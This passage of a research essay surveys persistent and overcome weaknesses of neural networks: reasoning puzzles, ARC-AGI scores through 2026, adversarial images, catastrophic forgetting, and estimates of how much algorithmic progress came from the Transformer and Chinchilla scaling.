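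Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude as a co-author and which Lawsen later described as partly a joke. Its decisive objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to them as failures. Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions don't fit into a model's output, and that models could write a short program that produces the moves.

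The argument about length explains only part of the result. Solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, far above the limit of 64,000 in Apple's experiments. But ten disks take just 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy was already close to zero. A group in Spain reran the tests for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Without the impossible puzzles, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travelers, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

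Small errors that compound would produce such a collapse even without a hard limit. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right finishes 1,023 moves without a mistake about 36% of the time. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant described a workaround in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by giving each move to fresh copies of a small model and letting the copies vote. As with arithmetic, this helps only if someone can divide the task into steps in advance.

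### ARC-AGI: five slow years

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a better test of how well a solver handles unfamiliar problems, because every puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the 2019 version.

In a 2020 competition, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse, and GPT-4o solved only about 5% in 2024. Neural networks first did well in that year's competition. The best scored above 50% using test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

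OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had reached 75.7% on ARC-AGI, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* also reports that combined systems were already above 81%. A close observer would therefore have known that the test was nearly beaten. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version.

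That version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. The o3 model that OpenAI later released scored about 3%. According to IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.1 reached 17.6%, GPT-5.2 reached more than 50% in December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1%. ARC Prize's results list GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026. The second version lasted about 16 months, compared with five years for the first.

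Part of this rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles secret, but a company can generate millions of similar ones and train a model on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* says this has probably happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC numbering of colors in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

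Very small networks have also done surprisingly well. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45% on the first version of the ARC benchmark with only seven million parameters. It runs its internal vectors through the same network repeatedly, which adds sequential steps without writing any tokens.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

In the video games of the third version, released in March 2026, a player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

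The score rewards efficiency. If a good human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model needs $a$, the level counts for

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person to finish a level scores 25% on it. ARC Prize stops the model at five times the person's number of actions, so the model scores either zero or at least 4% on each level. This makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model can improve a great deal before it finishes any hard levels, and once it can finish them, halving its actions quadruples its score.

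When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A few weeks later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, which ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* called surprising. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, still low enough that the gap looked open when *Current Limitations of LLMs* came out. That month The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores would seem unimportant once models had better memory.

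The guess about memory was a good one. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model could carry over notes from one move to the next but lost its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well when the software kept that reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it uses the same set-up for every company to keep the comparison fair. It has since published results for both:

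| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

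The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Keeping the reasoning also cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to about $19,000.

The right-hand column is the better guide to what a product can do, because a company can leave the setting on and human players also remember their own thoughts. But the setting can't explain the whole rise, since the best score in the standard set-up alone went from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but the companies haven't explained what changed in their training.

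Software around the model could raise scores greatly by itself. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan with it. They reached 99% in July without changing any weights, when the best official score was far lower. Their score is for the 25 public games, which developers can study and which are easier than the secret ones. ARC Prize had warned in March that success on these games often doesn't carry over. In one of its own trials, special software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

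The gap has closed less evenly among smaller and open models. In ARC Prize's November results, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but 2.6% on the third. Yet *No Silver Bullets in Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The system used short series of actions to test guesses about a game's rules, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many choices in design, inference and training rather than to any single component.

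Competition entries, which run without internet access on limited hardware, improved as sharply on ARC-AGI-2. The winning score was 24% in 2025. A year later, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won the first grand prize with 91.25%, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reported.

### The 2024 forecasts, scored

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* attached probabilities to five statements in mid-2024, before o1. All five now look true, though some need interpretation:

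| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving at block problems and ARC as they scale | 75% | True, but mostly because of reasoning training |
| A language model on its own reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | True if o3 counts as a language model on its own |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% | True; GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% |
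| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) does so | 75% | True; GPT-6 scored 98.5% and Claude Opus 5 97.5% |
| The existing design, with tools, improves until it can do original AI research | 65% | Probably true, at least for small projects |

o3 made many attempts at each puzzle, and OpenAI had trained it on some of the public ones. But it used no outside program to find or test the rules, so it wasn't a hybrid in the essay's sense. The last forecast had no precise test, as its author acknowledged. The AI agent that wrote addition into the weights of two language models did a small piece of original AI research. On larger questions, Faisal cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude, which is original mathematics. Companies don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't confirm that the architecture is still the one from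 2024.

A common way to score forecasts is to average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If all five count as true, the essay's forecasts score 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Without the forecast about a language model on its own, they score 0.10. Five related forecasts are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the one large error is informative. The author thought that help for a model's weak reasoning would probably come from software built around it, and gave only a 10% chance to training the model itself to reason better, which OpenAI did within months.

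## Weaknesses that have lasted: adversarial images and forgetting

Most of the gaps described so far have closed, at least on some demanding test, so they are a biased sample. We can't know that a weakness needed only a small fix until someone finds the fix. The bias also lowers estimates of how long gaps last. Long-range memory took 27 years, long addition about seven, composed pictures about three and long sentences in translation about two, an average of roughly ten years. But two weaknesses are still open. Image classifiers make mistakes when someone changes a picture very slightly, as researchers found in 2013, and networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new, as researchers have known since 1989. Including these two at their current ages of 13 and 37 years raises the average to about 15, and it will keep rising until both have closed.

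Adversarial images and forgetting were chosen because they have lasted, so they can't show what share of weaknesses are eventually overcome. They are more useful for testing explanations of why other weaknesses were overcome. If the explanation is workarounds, commercial pressure or tests that are easy to run, that factor should be missing in these two cases.

### Changes too small to see

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or truck. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a classifier's answer. They found a change that people can barely see for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, although they had expected good classifiers to ignore such changes. AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labeled a series of altered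 pictures that looked normal "ostrich". Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples.

Random noise is much less harmful than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, although these were far easier to read. Changes made for one network also fooled others, in 2% to 87% of cases depending on the pair, so the weakness wasn't specific to a single training run.

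Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial images to networks' almost linear behavior, which lets many tiny effects add up. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here between 0 and 1. Suppose a network multiplies each number by 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. If each number randomly rises or falls by 0.03, the effects mostly cancel and the total shifts by about 0.08. If each change is instead chosen to shift the total in the same direction, the total shifts by 4.6, about 55 times as much.

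Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They generated pictures that a network assigned to one class with over 90% confidence, and measured how many independent directions the pictures varied in. Real photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20 directions. The pictures generated for the cat class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and most looked like noise to people. Because the region of pictures that the network classifies as cats extends in almost every direction, it comes close to every picture, including any photograph of a truck. Across 18 networks, those that were harder to fool had regions that extended in fewer directions, but even the best network's regions extended in about 250. This fits the explanation but does not prove that shrinking the regions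 would remove the weakness.

### What adversarial training bought

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and allows each of a picture's 3,072 numbers to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right under every change within that limit. Nobody can try every change, so a published score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better search for changes that fool the classifier can lower the score.

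The main remedy is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for a harmful change $\delta$ to the picture $x$ and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network gives the right label $y$ anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_j| \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss. The search makes a training step about nine times as expensive as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how far this has raised the best scores, in percent:

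| Best classifier from | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2023 | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |

The robust score rose more in the first year (over 15 points) than in the next five years combined (under 15). The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained on 300 million artificial images and still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026.

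Robust classifiers are also less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers. On average, they were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than networks of the same or a similar design on the standard CIFAR-10 test, and 17.5 points less accurate on the version with 100 classes. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right, and the 2024 record holder for robustness makes about 13 times as many mistakes on the same unaltered images.

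Scale alone is very unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes and extrapolated that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times what their record model used. That many operations would take 25,000 top-end processors some 3,000 years. In a small study, they also found that people agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the altered pictures, because some had changed so much that, for example, a horse no longer looked like one. The gap between networks and people is therefore about 16 points, rather than the 26 that a perfect human score would imply.

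Changes to components have helped a little. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a small network's robust accuracy by five points but modestly reduced its ordinary accuracy.

### Defenses that didn't hold

Many other defenses seemed to work much better until someone tested them properly. The usual tests search for harmful changes by following the network's gradient. A defense can make the gradient useless without making the network harder to fool, so the search fails and the defense gets a misleadingly high score.

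Defensive distillation, an early defense, trained a network on the output probabilities of another. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that the defense had stopped existing attacks only for superficial reasons. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten methods for spotting altered pictures, and none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients and failed.

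By then researchers knew that they had to test each defense with attacks adapted to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more defenses whose inventors had tried to do this. In 2024 a defense named Sabre, which a major security conference had accepted, was reported to have more than 90% robust accuracy. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) corrected one line of code in the evaluation and found that the true figure was 0%.

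Even the top of the leaderboard is uncertain. Bunzel names a model with 75.3% as the most robust, but a more suitable attack has since reduced its score on RobustBench to 73.1%, below the 2024 record. Some methods avoid the problem by proving that no change up to a certain size can fool the network, but these guarantees usually don't cover all the changes that people would fail to notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still call this simplified image problem "largely unsolved" in *Position*, a paper for a 2026 conference.

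### Learning that erases

Forgetting is an older problem than adversarial images, and it affects nearly every kind of neural network. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found in 1989 that training a network on new material could wipe out what it had learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning without this loss, is still a research goal.

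Two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose a network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and with both weights at 1 it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1). We now train it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this output, so training changes only the first weight, to 3. The new output is right, but the old one has become 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both right outputs, but training on the new input alone does not favor them over 3 and 1.

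*Replay* mixes old examples with the new ones. In the toy network, it leads training to 3 and −1. Replay is harder to use with large language models, because people who adapt someone else's model usually can't get its training data. *CLaaS* (2026) mentions one workaround, which is to have the model generate its own practice material.

*Protecting weights* means penalizing changes to those that mattered for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version from 2017, minimizes

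$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

where $F_i$ measures how important weight $i$ was. If the toy network uses squared error, and $\lambda$ and both $F_i$ are 1, it ends up with weights of 2 and 1. It then answers 2 where it should answer 3, and 3 where it should answer 2, so it has half forgotten the old task and half learned the new one. Other methods add new units for each task, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes, or restrict training to a small set of extra weights.

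*External memory* stores new facts outside the network. *DYNA* (2026) puts them in a graph of linked facts that an unchanged language model can consult. This is a workaround, because the model avoids forgetting only by not learning anything.

Larger models still forget, and *CLaaS* cites evidence that forgetting got worse as language models grew. As of October 2026 researchers were still publishing remedies, such as *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much knowledge models actually lose. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) deals with "spurious" forgetting, in which a model performs worse although it still has the knowledge.

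### What products do instead

The weights of a commercial language model normally stay fixed between releases. When a user corrects the model, the correction stays in the context window, and the software may also save it as a note for later conversations. Once a conversation gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reports that summaries and notes can garble information or omit what matters, and can preserve an early assumption that the model then tends to keep despite contrary evidence. To teach the model itself something new, the company trains it again and checks what else has changed.

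There are narrow exceptions. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) reported that MVTec had added continual learning to its software for factory cameras, so that a network can adapt when production changes. Such a network has to retain only a few classes, far less than a language model trained on much of what people have written.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the general problem is close to solved. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. That algorithm regularly resets units that the network hardly uses, which helps the network keep learning but doesn't by itself preserve what it knows. Sutton has a stake in the answer, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually.

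### Three explanations

Progress on adversarial examples has probably been slowed by the lack of an easy way to confirm that a defense works. Experiments take little compute, since CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. But while it's easy to check whether a network got a long sum right, a classifier that has survived every known attack may still fail against the next one. As a result, researchers spent years building on defenses that didn't work. This doesn't explain why forgetting has lasted, because anyone can measure forgetting by training a small network on two tasks in turn.

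Adversarial images have mostly lacked a workaround. The obvious one would have been a detector, but all ten tested in 2017 failed. Forgetting does have workarounds, since notes, retrieval and retraining all work to some extent. These may have prolonged the weakness by making a real repair less urgent. However, calculators also made it less urgent to repair models' arithmetic, and models learned to add long numbers anyway.

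RobustBench lists more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, but companies have had less commercial reason to adopt the results. Robust training costs more and makes a classifier worse for every honest user, in return for protection against attackers who may never come. Companies have a stronger reason to fix forgetting because, as Patel has argued, a model that learned on the job would be much more useful.

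Pressure to do well on prominent tests may still explain some of why these weaknesses have lasted while others were overcome. In a comment on *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a reader argued, using ARC-AGI as an example, that once forecasters treat a test as important, laboratories train for it, and a high score is then weaker evidence of general ability. By contrast, none of the forecasts and bets described earlier concerned accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

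None of the three explanations fits both cases. A better candidate is how strictly success is judged. A robust classifier has to withstand every small change, and a continual learner has to keep everything it knew. The weaknesses that have been overcome were judged less strictly. For example, getting 18 out of 20 sums right at 300 digits looked like success. If models had to be right at every length, length generalization would still be unsolved too. Classifiers would have looked fairly good in 2013 if they only had to cope with random noise.

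These weaknesses may have lasted because the known repairs also take away something the network already does well, whereas stretching a position encoding did little harm. But Mohsenvand's arithmetic training also made a model worse at following instructions at first, which was a case of forgetting. With only two cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits after the fact.

### The small change nobody has found

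Perhaps both weaknesses look lasting only because nobody has found the right small change yet. Many of the weaknesses that have been overcome looked just as lasting shortly before they were fixed. Mamba's failure at parity seemed built into its whole family of networks until researchers widened the range of one value.

The best evidence for this view comes from *A Deafening Silence* (2026), in which Han, Song and Park froze different parts of language models during further training to see where forgetting happens. Much of it was in the output vectors of tokens that rarely appear in the new text, as when a model trained mostly on English moves to Korean. They then changed one line of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. In seven of eight set-ups, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without impairing how well the models learned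 the new material. The eighth set-up was unstable. Combined with replay, the change removed 80% in one test. The change has to be made during training, because repairing the same vectors afterward recovered less than 5%.

That is a large effect for one line of code, 37 years after the original finding. But used alone, it leaves at least a third of the forgetting in place, and it applies where much of the vocabulary is rare or missing in the new text. Han and colleagues also measured further training on a new body of text, which is very different from learning from users every day for years.

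No comparable result exists for images. After 13 years, the best method is still a more compute-intensive version of the one Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014.

The "not yet" reply fits any open weakness, however long it lasts, so it can't help predict when one will be fixed. The rule of thumb applied earlier to the Transformer gives adversarial images a 13/16, or 81%, chance of lasting at least three more years, and forgetting a 37/40, or 93%, chance. I would put the second number lower after the October result, but it is a reasonable starting point for anyone who would otherwise assume that every weakness is fixed within a few years.

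The age of a weakness doesn't show that fixing it requires a new architecture, either. Adversarial images and forgetting have both already persisted through a change of architecture. Language models built on Transformers still forget. Salvatore and colleagues tested a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, that processes images with a Transformer, and found the same oversized regions. Its region for a string of random letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

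## How much of overall progress came from large changes

Simply counting the weaknesses that have been overcome treats a repaired position encoding as equal to the Transformer. To compare how much each change contributed to overall progress, researchers estimate how much computation it saves. Large changes account for much more of the total than most of the individual cases suggest. By one estimate, one new architecture, the Transformer, supplied nearly three quarters of the efficiency gained up to 2023.

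### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate in four steps:

1. Train a model the old way with an amount of computation $C$ and measure its performance $p$.
2. Train a model with the improvement and the same $C$, and measure its performance $p^*$.
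3. Estimate the computation $C'$ that the old way would need to reach $p^*$.
4. The gain is $C'/C$.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test after $10^{22}$ training operations, and a new method raises the score to 70% with the same number of operations. If the old method would have needed $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations to reach 70%, the gain is a factor of 5.

Training a larger model just for step 3 is expensive, so Davidson and colleagues looked for larger models that already existed. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on mathematics and factual questions. GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. The gain would be much smaller on a test where tools don't help.

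Most estimates of overall progress avoid choosing a skill and use the loss instead, meaning the average error in predicting the next token.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard texts. They assumed that the loss $L$ falls as the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ grow, and that better methods make both go further each year:

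$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{nt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{dt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time in years since a reference date, and $n$ and $d$ are the rates of progress. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so their sum is the overall rate. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and kept one that predicted left-out models well. That version implied that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

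The ten best versions combined gave a slightly faster rate, which led to an estimated total gain of about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Later papers often quote this figure as covering 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called the estimate a naive extrapolation, because no gain in their data reached even 10,000-fold. They put the Transformer's own gain at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, which is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, most of the progress came from a steady stream of other improvements.

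The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, calls this "clearly false". Ho cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate of growth might be up to nine times slower.

### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total from experiments. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss:

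| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each operation | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The 2017 encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled the network's efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues expected a 3.55x gain from combining the normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule, but measured only 1.33x. They compare the gap to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping old parts into a modern network one at a time therefore exaggerates what each change contributed.

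They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family's best results:

$$L - 1.9 = K\,C^{-s}$$

The floor of 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger $s$ means extra computation helps more. The value was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with 2017-style parts and 0.067 for the LSTM. Six years of refinements had hardly changed how much the Transformer gained from extra computation, but the LSTM gained much less.

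The Transformer's advantage grows with size. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. If the curves continue to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer would cut the computation needed by a factor of 352.

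### Chinchilla and the 88%

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing training computation differently between parameters and text. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with more computation must divide it between more parameters and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for parameters. With ten times the computation, their rule gives a model 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Kaplan's group was wrong partly because they used small test models and didn't count some of the parameters.

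By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the mistake gives a gain of a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ operations, 3.7 at the 2023 level and about 18 at $10^{24}$. This assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule, which isn't certain for many models.

Because gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
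| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total. "Everything else" consists of the component changes they measured and a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, which they took from other studies. The figure of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times the total. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements that they didn't test could explain the difference.

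The 88% includes Chinchilla scaling as well as new architectures, though it can be misread as the share from new architectures alone. Chinchilla scaling had a large effect but was a very small change, since developers kept the network's design and only trained smaller models on more text.

Mixture of experts may also account for more of the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that put its gain at 7 for $10^{22}$ operations, or even 20 for $10^{20}$, and found that the gain grows with scale. With a factor of 7 instead of 2, the total would be about 11,800. The Transformer's share would fall to 63%, and the share of mixture of experts, a component change, would be 21%, more than that of Chinchilla scaling.

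### How one invention can look like steady progress

The computation behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, growth at that pace increases the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 63% a year, so after six years it would be 19 times as large. If everyone had switched to the Transformer in 2017, then stopped inventing things and only bought enough chips to sustain that growth, the models would have shown six years of exponential progress in algorithms when compared with LSTMs and none when compared with the 2017 Transformer.

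This is probably much of the reason Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with only a fifth of the gains. Their main formula has no term for an advantage that grows with scale, so it attributes the growth to the passage of time. They also tested three versions in which the response to scale could change over the years. These fitted almost as well, so their data can't clearly distinguish the two explanations.

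It also means a developer with little computing power has benefited much less. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of only about 76-fold since the LSTM at the smallest scale they tested, even after adding generous outside estimates for better data and tokenizers.

### Extending the curves 100,000-fold

The LSTM runs stopped at around $10^{17}$ operations, so the figures for 2023 lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI called this kind of extrapolation heroic. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes can change the total greatly. With the curves held in place at $10^{16}$ operations, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger.

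The Transformer's share is less sensitive than the total. If the other factors stay the same, it is about 63% in the low case and 78% in the high case. A bigger worry is that the curves might bend beyond the tested range, which adjusting the slopes would not reveal. Researchers have also spent much more time learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which are too short for the Transformer's direct access to distant words to help much.

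*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a network of 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, while earlier studies put the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times. Neither project had enough computing power to test its main conclusion at the scale where it matters most.

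### The case for many small gains

People who train models often describe progress differently. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", changes that get more out of the same compute. Most multiply its effect by about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. Amodei guessed that together they give a factor of about 4 a year. Eight improvements of 1.2 would be enough for that if they multiplied fully, which the Model T problem makes doubtful. Companies keep most of these improvements secret, so a study of published methods would miss them.

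The best public data on small improvements comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. On average, each record improved on the previous one by under 5%.

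METR used Claude to help sort the records by how hard the idea was to think of. Shallow changes, such as installing a newer software library, and moderate ones, such as adapting a known technique, together gave a factor of about 21. That is 89% of the total on the logarithmic scale, almost the same share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to just two changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 of the improvements, and by its rough estimates each saved between half a second and four seconds.

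However, the contest's design nearly guaranteed this result. It began with a Transformer, which ruled out a repeat of the largest gain, and its fixed size hid any advantage that grows with scale. Many early records also only applied research that was already public. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's own analysis of the speedrun, spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2 and estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year. The contest's founder has said some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. But a few ideas have been used elsewhere, most notably Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun that Moonshot AI later used for its Kimi K2 model.

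Automated research is also well suited to finding small gains, since a short run is enough to test each one. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer. The better agent cut training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

### Gains after pre-training

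None of these measurements includes improvements developers make to a model after pre-training. Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods for doing this in 2023 and found that most helped more on the tests they targeted than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original run, but some methods made the model need much more computation to use. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions helped as much on a mathematics test as increasing training computation by a factor of over 26, but each answer took 200 times as much computation.

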